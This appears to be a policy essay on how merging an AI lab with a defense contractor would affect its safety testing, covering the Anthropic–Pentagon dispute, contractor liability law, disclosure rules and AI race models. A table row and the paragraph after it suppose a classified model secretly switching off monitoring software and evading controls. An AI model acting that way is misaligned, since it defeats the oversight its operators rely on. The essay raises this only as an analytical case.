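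Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson read the whole list as describing deliberate, deceptive attacks, which are very different from an open contract restriction that the Pentagon dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern, that the majority's reading turns ordinary license terms into security threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court, so its alarm is predictable, but the quoted passages support its reading.

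Henderson also pointed out that, under the ruling, the next supplier must accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. In the testing condition, that makes R negative for any lab that wants limits, even one that has never had a dispute with the Pentagon.

The two rulings disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking in public, while Katsas concluded that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Whether the penalty fell mainly on disclosure, as Lin's ruling implies, or on refusal, as Katsas's does, the Pentagon penalized one of the practices that make up a safety incentive. The dispute is weaker evidence about testing, because nobody in the Pentagon objected to Anthropic testing its model.

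On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, and that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond before acting. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive. If the full court sided with Henderson, a lab that set limits would risk losing only the Pentagon's business.

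### Whether the leverage is money or legal power

The Pentagon's spending on Anthropic was too small to explain its power over the company. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. A year of that spending would cover less than three days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing power. Dubach roughly estimated that all government work made up 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

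Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. Most of the threatened loss came from the government's power over other companies. Hegseth's announcement would have forced every military contractor to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

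The testing condition can show the difference if c is the profit the lab would lose by refusing. Suppose Anthropic would earn a 10 percent profit on $100 million of Pentagon work, so that c is 10, in millions of dollars. With R and qL at their base values of 7 and 5, the benefit of refusing is 12, which exceeds c, so the company refuses. If it would also lose $2 billion of other revenue at the same margin, c rises to 210 and the company gives in.

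Anthropic refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to block the worst measures, and Lin did block the ban on contractors doing other business with it. Its leaders may also have cared about more than profit, since they said dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Anthropic's estimate of lost revenue should be treated with some caution, because the company made it to persuade a court that it was suffering harm. The surviving designation is also narrower than the measures the estimate covered, though Reuters reported in September that Anthropic put its lost business in the billions.

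The government also has powers unrelated to buying, and it can use them on any lab, whoever owns it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order most likely relied on export control rules, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

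But the government doesn't always act as one buyer, so a lab that offends the Pentagon may keep other agencies as customers. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by spring, according to press reports in the court record. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic, and the next day Michael replied that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

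The Pentagon's threat also depended on being able to replace Claude. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of the change shows that a lab can lose this customer in about six months.

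### Refusing after a merger

If a prime bought a lab, the Pentagon could threaten much more of the combined company's ordinary income. Suppose the prime earns $4 billion a year in profit from military work, and the lab wants to refuse the same use as before. If the prime's managers fear that refusing would also cost them 1 percent of that profit, c rises from 10 to 50, which exceeds the gain of 12 from refusing. Any expected loss above 0.05 percent of the profit, or $2 million, would make the company accept.

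Courts would also find this pressure harder to review. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and objected to the measures it took beyond that. Anthropic could sue over a public designation that cut it off from other customers. But if a prime lost a close competition for a missile contract a year after its lab refused a request, it would struggle to prove that the refusal was the reason. The Pentagon might not need to threaten anything, because the prime's managers could foresee the risk and overrule the lab themselves.

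Ownership would also weaken the limits. Anthropic's restrictions applied to the military through agreements with companies such as Palantir that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, and Anthropic could refuse to change those restrictions. If Palantir owned Anthropic, Palantir's executives could rewrite them whenever they wanted. The lab's chief executive might also need the owner's permission to publish an essay or give an interview like those Amodei used to make the disagreement public.

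The Pentagon replaced Claude in about six months, but it couldn't replace Lockheed Martin's fighter jets in that time, so it would hesitate to exclude a merged company entirely. That could limit the damage a merger does to safety incentives, and the prime could also use its bargaining power to defend its lab's limits. But it would probably prefer to use that power on prices and production orders, which matter far more to its profits.

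The other reason is that a prime has its own interest in weapons that work. If the lab's engineers warned that a model could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, the prime might delay the weapon to protect its reputation, and the Pentagon might welcome the delay. But a system that monitors Americans can work perfectly for the buyer and the contractor while harming the people it watches, so neither has a commercial reason to restrict it. A merger would therefore threaten Anthropic's limit on surveillance more than its limit on autonomous weapons.

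Independence doesn't guarantee that a lab will refuse. OpenAI was independent when it made its agreement in February, and Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity, while their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. One refusal among four labs is too little evidence to judge how much ownership matters, but it shows that a lab can refuse when it gets little of its income from the military and its leaders can decide for themselves. A merger with a prime would change both conditions.

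## Who bears the loss when a military supplier's product fails

A merger could also change the lab's loss from an accident (L in the testing condition). US law lets military suppliers pass part of that loss to victims or taxpayers. The more of a lab's work those protections cover, the less the lab gains by preventing accidents.

Liability makes a firm careful by charging it for harm it does to other people. In the earlier example, with the other terms at their base values, a firm that had to pay for all $2 billion of damage would run the test at any cost up to $106 million instead of $11 million. Firms often pay less than the full damage because some victims never sue, others can't prove what caused their injuries, and a firm may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone.

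Suppose that $80 million of the firm's $100 million loss is compensation to victims and the rest is lost sales. If a legal protection removes the compensation, L falls from 100 to 20, and the left side of the condition falls from 12 to 8. The right side is still 11, so the firm drops the test, although an accident would hurt as many people as before. The Pentagon could get the firm to run the test again by repaying at least 30 percent of the test's cost.

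### Equipment built to the government's design

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, though the military's contract required one that opened outward. A jury sided with the father, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), named after Sikorsky's parent company, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that military suppliers can escape liability for a design defect if they meet three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

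Without the third condition, the defense "would create some incentive for the manufacturer to withhold knowledge of risks", according to a passage in Boyle that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in 1993. A supplier might lose its contract if it warned of a risk, and it would not be liable for staying silent.

The government contractor defense requires a supplier to warn the Pentagon only of dangers it knows about. Suppose a lab builds a model to approved specifications, skips its safety test and never learns that the model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. It keeps the defense because it knew of nothing to warn about. If it runs the test, finds the fault and tells the Pentagon, it also keeps the defense, but it has paid for the test and may have endangered the contract. It loses the defense only if it finds the fault and hides it. The defense therefore encourages a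 lab to disclose what it knows but gives it no reason to find out more.

Labs might struggle to meet the first condition. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much cooling it wants but not how to build the unit, and the maker is still liable for leaving out a safety feature. The defense generally doesn't protect the maker of a stock model either. A contract for an AI model that summarizes intelligence reports to a certain accuracy is much like the air conditioner order. In the theory of Hart and colleagues, vague contracts tempt a supplier to skimp, but such contracts also tend to leave the supplier liable for the result.

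Even traditional suppliers run into this difficulty. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2022) describes an asbestos case against the gasket maker John Crane. The judge found that the company had met the condition about warnings, but refused to dismiss the claim because the experts disagreed about whether the military's specifications had explicitly required asbestos.

A more exact demand from the Pentagon could shift risk away from the lab. If a contract set a maximum refusal rate, and a model trained to meet it then helped a soldier with a request it should have refused, the lab could argue that the government had chosen that behavior. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", from the disputed OpenAI document, is probably too vague to support that argument.

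### Government orders and government indemnity

An older protection covers contractors who carry out orders. In the 1940 case Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co., a contractor's work building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of some landowners' property. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for work the government had authorized, provided the government had valid power to authorize it. A contractor that exceeds its orders loses this immunity. If officers told a lab's engineers to connect a model to a weapon, the lab might be immune for making the connection. It would have a much weaker case if the model then misread a radar image, because the officers had not ordered that error.

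Under the third protection, an indemnity, victims can still collect, but the government pays. Public Law 85-804 lets the Pentagon and other agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. Under the standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), the contract must define the risk, the contractor's insurance pays first, and the contractor bears its own deductible. The agency head must also find the payment "just and reasonable". The clause does not require the government to approve a design, so in principle the Pentagon could grant an indemnity for a commercial model bought unchanged.

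Even if senior managers cause the accident through willful misconduct, the clause covers the contractor for claims by injured outsiders, though not for damage to its own property or for the government's claims against it. But the clause excludes lost profit, so a lab that had to withdraw its model would still lose the sales, which are the $20 million left over in the example.

The military services have also used Public Law 85-804 to protect contractors from the cost of cleaning up pollution. GAO's *Environmental Cleanup* (1994) describes this practice and notes that agencies must report every use of the law to Congress each year. A separate statute covers research and development. DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, limits Public Law 85-804 to work that the research statute can't cover.

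### Suits from the battlefield

Until April 2026, some courts gave contractors in war zones much broader protection from liability. On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Nayeb worked there for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor. The Army had vetted him and approved his hiring under a program that favored Afghan workers. But Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible, because its supervisors had let him walk around the base alone and check out tools that he used to make the bomb.

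Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted Nayeb before the explosion, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and sued Fluor. The lower courts rejected the suit, holding that state injury law cannot apply to contractors under military command in combat, even if they disobeyed their instructions.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the victim is suing over, and the Army had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's lax supervision. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor must pay. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a trial would invite judges and juries to second-guess military decisions, because Fluor would probably blame the Army for clearing Nayeb. Thomas answered that the appeals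 court itself had concluded that Hencely's claims did not require judging whether the military had acted reasonably.

The ruling raises L for contractors that break their instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that they would reconsider their approach to risk and their prices. Higher prices would pass some of the loss back to the Pentagon, although a contractor with a good safety record could then underbid a careless one. Congress could also undo the change by passing a new statutory shield, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). It has already passed one for contractors that test atomic weapons.

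Liability for harm involving an AI model depends on who made the decision that caused the harm. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military decides how to use the model. If an officer let the model choose targets without a human check and civilians died, a court would probably treat that choice as the military's own. If the contract required safety tests and the lab had skipped them, the victims could accuse the lab of violating its instructions, as Hencely accused Fluor. So a lab that accepts the clause gives up control over how the military uses its model and probably takes on less liability.

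It is uncertain how much any of these protections changes the number of accidents. The majorities in Boyle and Hencely reasoned from legal principle and incentives, without accident records. Hausman's study of nuclear reactors doesn't resolve the question because the limit on owners' liability for a catastrophe applied both to the reactors that utilities sold and to those they kept. Before April 2026, some courts allowed suits like Hencely's and others did not, so comparing contractors in war zones during that period might be a better test. But serious accidents are rare, and a large contractor might face suits in several courts, which would make the comparison less clear.

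### When soldiers and consumers use the same model

A supporter of a merger could reply that these protections apply to government work, mostly to work done on government instructions, so a lab's consumer products would stay exposed. As a reading of the law, this is largely right. A company's missile contracts don't protect it from a lawsuit by a customer its chatbot has harmed, and people have already sued over harm from Grok. Courts have disagreed about whether Boyle covers even the government's nonmilitary purchases. In *Mary Carley v. Wheeled Coach*, a federal appeals court extended the defense to the maker of an ambulance, but that extension concerns products the government buys and would not cover a chatbot sold to the public.

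The reply is stronger when the lab sells the same model to both markets. Suppose military accidents account for $5 million of the lab's $100 million loss and consumer accidents for the rest, in line with Dubach's estimate of the government's share of OpenAI's revenue. Even a complete shield for military accidents would lower L only to 95. The left side would be 11.75, still above 11, so the lab would run the test. Soldiers would benefit from consumers' right to sue, because the same test finds faults that affect both groups. The lab would drop the test only if the shield covered more than a fifth of its expected loss.

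The benefit disappears once the military and consumer versions diverge. A lab may adapt a model for classified work by training it on military data or removing some of its refusals, and testing those changes prevents no consumer accidents. If the lab builds the military version to detailed specifications and the contractor defense removes the compensation it would owe, L is back to 20 and the lab skips the test. A merger with a prime would probably lead to more such versions, since a missile needs software written for that missile. The specifications for that work are also more likely to be precise enough to satisfy Boyle.

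A merger could also raise L. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so an indebted lab has less to lose from an enormous claim than a rich one does. SpaceX had far more resources than xAI when it took over xAI and its debts. The effect may be small, though, because xAI became a subsidiary, and US law does not normally make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes.

### The gas turbines at xAI's data center

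In June 2026 the US government tried to stop a lawsuit over the power supply of an AI lab's data center that served the military along with other customers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI and a subsidiary that April, alleging that they had installed and run 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the air permits that the Clean Air Act requires. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt. The case concerns pollution, not Grok's behavior, so it is only indirect evidence about liability for AI models.

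On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), to let the government join the case and end it. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, but any penalties go to the Treasury, and the department argued that only the executive branch can decide whether to pursue those penalties. It also warned that shutting off the turbines would threaten AI work that supports military operations. According to Lawfare, the department usually stops such suits by saying that it is prosecuting the polluter itself, but it was not doing so here.

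The department's evidence included a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports Stanley as saying that Project Maven, the military's targeting program, was already using Grok and had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The quoted passages don't specify how much of that work Grok did, and Maven had originally run on Claude. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI made a similar argument to the Fifth Circuit on 12 October in support of the government's request to pause the case.

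The courts have so far rejected these arguments. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, and on 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the suit but could not dismiss it. Brown found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that would give the government that power, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The ruling did not settle whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses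 Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

The intervention has therefore not removed xAI's potential loss. It also did not depend on the merger with SpaceX. The government based its argument on the military's use of Grok, and xAI had won its Pentagon contract before the merger, so an independent lab could receive the same help. Musk's close alliance with President Trump may explain the government's effort as well as Grok's military value does.

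The government can withhold this kind of help, whereas a company can claim the contractor defense in court even if officials object. In the same months that the Justice Department was defending xAI, the Pentagon was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic. A lab that expects to need the government's support in a lawsuit has one more reason not to refuse its requests.

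## What military secrecy does to disclosure about AI risks

Victims who sue a lab need its disclosures to show what went wrong, and customers who want to pay extra for a careful lab need disclosures to identify one. Existing laws excuse military work from much of that disclosure, so a merger that put more of a lab's work under military contracts would reduce what outsiders learn even if the rules stayed the same.

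### What labs must publish, and the exceptions for security

Labs began publishing safety information voluntarily, with no obligation to cover military versions of their models. A system card is a report released with a new model that describes the lab's tests and their results. Most labs have also published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page system card for its Claude 4 models. Two weeks later it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic said in a short post that these models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, but outsiders could not verify this.

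The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, then made part of this compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. (A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.) They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15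 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

SB 53 has several exceptions for national security. Developers may redact their published documents to protect it, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

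The exception for contracts could matter most, because the Pentagon writes the contracts. A standard clause in its purchasing rules bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about a contract, or any related program, without approval. The prototype agreements that labs use now don't automatically carry that clause, but a prime's missile contract often would.

Incident reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year, omitting anything that would compromise national security. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the safety test's cost in the base case.

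A merger could bring a small lab under the stricter duties, because the $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue and any large prime exceeds it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would face those duties anyway, because their own revenue is far above the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever their makers are based, and it relies more on oversight by regulators than on publication. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, whose officials must keep business secrets confidential. The Act excludes AI systems that organizations use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion mentions only systems, while the one for scientific research also mentions models. A general-purpose model on sale to the European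 public therefore probably stays covered even if the Pentagon uses it. A version built for the Pentagon and never offered in Europe would fall outside the Act.

### One model in two versions

Suppose a lab sells a model to the public, then trains a second version for the Pentagon on classified data and removes some of its refusals. Under SB 53 the second version probably still counts as a frontier model, because the law counts the computing power used for both the original and later training. Giving it to the Pentagon also appears to count as deploying it. The lab would therefore have to publish a report on the classified version and would need an exception to withhold any of it. The table traces four hypothetical facts about the two versions.

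| Fact | The public | Regulators | Rival labs | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public version gives useful help with a biological weapon in 2 percent of test runs | Summary in the system card | Summary, and the AI Office can ask for details | Same as the public | Can read the card and ask for more |
| The classified version does so in 20 percent | At most a note that the lab removed something | The same note in California, nothing in Europe | Same as the public | Learns it from the lab or its own testers |
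| The classified version mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a troop carrier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Learns it from the lab or its own testers |
| On a Pentagon network, the classified version secretly switches off monitoring software | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing | Learns it if someone notices |

SB 53 doesn't cover the ambulance error because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include targeting in a lawful military operation. The lab would still have a legal reason to warn the Pentagon, since it would lose the contractor defense from the Boyle case if it hid a known danger.

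The monitoring incident falls outside SB 53's reporting requirement for two reasons. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's own controls, but here the Pentagon ran the controls. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so a lab in that position might never learn of the incident.

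Commercial customers would want to know about that incident, because the two versions share most of their training and the public one may have the same tendency. Rival labs could check their own models for it. But an enemy might also benefit from knowing that the Pentagon's monitoring can fail, so there is a real reason for secrecy.

Employees could get around only some of these limits. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An engineer working on the classified version could report to a cleared federal official, but giving classified details to an uncleared state official could be a crime.

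### Why disclosure affects caution

Secrecy lowers R, the premium customers pay for safety, because they can reward only the safety they can see. Suppose it hides the lab's testing from customers who pay half of that premium. R falls from 7 to 3.5, which lowers the left side of the testing condition to 3.5 + 5 = 8.5. The right side is still 11, so the lab drops the test. Losing any more than a seventh of the premium would also make the lab drop the test, because R has to be at least 6.

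If no customer can see the testing, R is zero. Buyers might guess that half of all labs run the test and pay every lab a little extra, but a lab would receive the extra whether or not it ran the test.

Secrecy would have a much smaller effect if it covered only the classified version. If it hid only government work, which Dubach estimated at 5 percent of OpenAI's business, R would fall to 6.65 and the lab would still run the test. For R to halve, secrecy would have to spread to the commercial product. A prime could cause that by putting all of the lab's publications through the prime's security review, or by moving the lab's best testers into a classified facility where their results would stay. Engineers who work on both versions may also say less about either because they are unsure what they can disclose.

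How much customers would pay for visible safety is uncertain. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll shows an interest in safety but doesn't measure what anyone would spend on it.

### The confidential review of new models

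The US government set up its own review of frontier models in 2026 and kept most of it secret. Under an executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered", and their developers may submit them for review before release, as Klare describes. The order also lets the government classify how it makes that decision, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

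Officials went through the detailed framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Semafor reported that it covers cybersecurity risks and that the government wants access to the most powerful models 30 days before release. Outsiders do not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that, in the same discussions, technology companies were also pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

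In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The White House still hadn't published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that month. The secrecy has also divided the industry. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Fortune's source, and smaller labs fear that the rules will entrench the companies that took part in the discussions. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

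Some secrecy makes sense, because a lab that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of the weaknesses that testers look for could help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding the thresholds or the procedure. Semafor's columnist points out that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods, but also thinks the government has little worth hiding yet, because the science of testing models is young. A customer who hears that a model passed a secret review can't tell how demanding the review was, so the review probably adds little to R.

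A required 30-day wait might also reduce the delay from testing, because a lab could run its own extra test during that month. dW would then fall from 1 to 0 and the right side from 11 to 10. If R has halved, the left side is 8.5, so the test still wouldn't be worth running.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses it. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that managers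 fix the problems.

The auditors' findings therefore go to the company's own directors. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. As Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it also leaves the companies free to develop models as fast as they like. A good auditor could still make a lab more careful, because directors who have read a warning will find it harder to claim ignorance in court, which raises L. But unless the company publishes the findings, customers learn only that an audit took place.

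In October, the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, told labs to report incidents to the government (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed with the companies that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

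A merger with a prime would complicate the audit and the committee. An auditor without security clearances could examine the public model but not the classified one, which might pose more risk with its refusals removed. If the committee belonged to the parent company's board, its members would also oversee billions of dollars of Pentagon business. They might take a warning about the lab's model seriously and still prefer not to disclose it.

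### Contracts that took a lawsuit to see

The public waited more than a year to see the terms of the labs' July 2025 military contracts. Biddle published the paperwork in September 2026, after The Intercept's lawsuit, with many pages heavily redacted by officials. The release included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. In the meantime, Anthropic and the Pentagon had publicly disputed a contract that outsiders could not read.

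The Freedom of Information Act, under which The Intercept sued, covers records held by federal agencies. If a prime owned the lab, the terms on which the lab supplied a missile program could be internal to the company, and a journalist could request them only if the Pentagon had obtained a copy. The most informative evidence so far about labs' military work might never have become public under that arrangement.

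### What insiders can learn instead

Secrecy can also improve testing. The Commerce Department's AI testing center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024. Under the new agreements, the companies hand over versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards, which evaluators can test in classified settings (JBizNews, *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). Releasing such versions to the public would be unwise, so cleared evaluators may find dangers that outside researchers could not.

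In the testing condition, q is how much the test reduces the chance of an accident, so better tests raise it. If secrecy cuts R to 3.5, the lab runs the test only when q is at least 0.075, up from 0.05. The cleared evaluators would have to make the test 50% more effective to make up for the lost premium. That seems possible for risks such as help with nuclear weapons, where the relevant knowledge is classified, but much less likely for everyday faults that thousands of ordinary users would notice sooner.

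The evaluators also need to be independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the White House had become involved in the center's work and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request had a plausible security reason, but it also removed, at least for a time, evaluators who don't answer to the American government.

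The Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until it has gone through realistic tests under the office's supervision, and the law bars the contractor's employees from conducting them. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support.

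A merger could lead those testers to examine more of a lab's work. A $200 million prototype agreement is too small to count automatically as a major program, though the director can include smaller programs. If a prime built the lab's model into a new missile, the missile would probably qualify as a major program, and the office would test the missile and model together. The office publishes a version of its yearly report to Congress, so outsiders might learn that the missile performed badly, but probably not that the model was the cause.

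Secrecy can make witnesses more candid, but it also keeps what they say from the public. After a serious crash, the Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality so that they can admit mistakes, and the Air Force keeps their testimony private. A second board then prepares a public report. Engineers at an AI lab might speak more freely under the same arrangement, and the public would still get an account of what happened.

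But the military has also used secrecy to withhold such an account from victims. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in United States v. Reynolds in 1953, and the widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded. Almost half a century later, one engineer's daughter found the declassified report, which described missing heat shields and contained little about the secret equipment. The government was the defendant in that case, but a lab's victims could face the same obstacle. Cutting the $80 million of compensation in the earlier example by a quarter would lower L from 100 to 80, where the firm is indifferent to running the test.

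Companies with listed shares must also disclose material risks to investors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be sued for hiding them. However, US securities rules bar classified information from their filings. In July 2025, for example, Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified program in its aircraft division without telling investors what had gone wrong.

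Materiality also depends on company size. A $100 million accident could be material for a small listed lab, but Lockheed Martin's yearly sales exceed $70 billion. If Lockheed owned the lab, its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the same accident was too small to disclose.

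## Whether fewer rivals would make labs more careful

A lab that waits gives its rivals time to get ahead, so the risk of waiting a month depends partly on how many rivals it has. In most economic models of AI races, labs with fewer competitors take more care, which would favor mergers between labs. A merger with a weapons maker doesn't reduce the number of competing labs, and under several of the same models it could make the race worse by raising the value of winning.

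### The race to be first

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

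A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e (for "enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely, by x, to cause a disaster. The gain equals the expected loss when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if that exceeds 1. When μ/(en) is below 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 67 percent for three teams and 50 percent for two.

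Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise encouraging teams to merge, but they found an exception when each team knows its own capability and not the others'. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, so that skimping on safety helps a team a lot, reducing three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 62.5 to 55.6 percent. If μ is 5, so that capability mostly decides the race, the same reduction raises the chance from 1.6 to 3 percent. In this model, fewer teams are safer mainly when the race is already dangerous.

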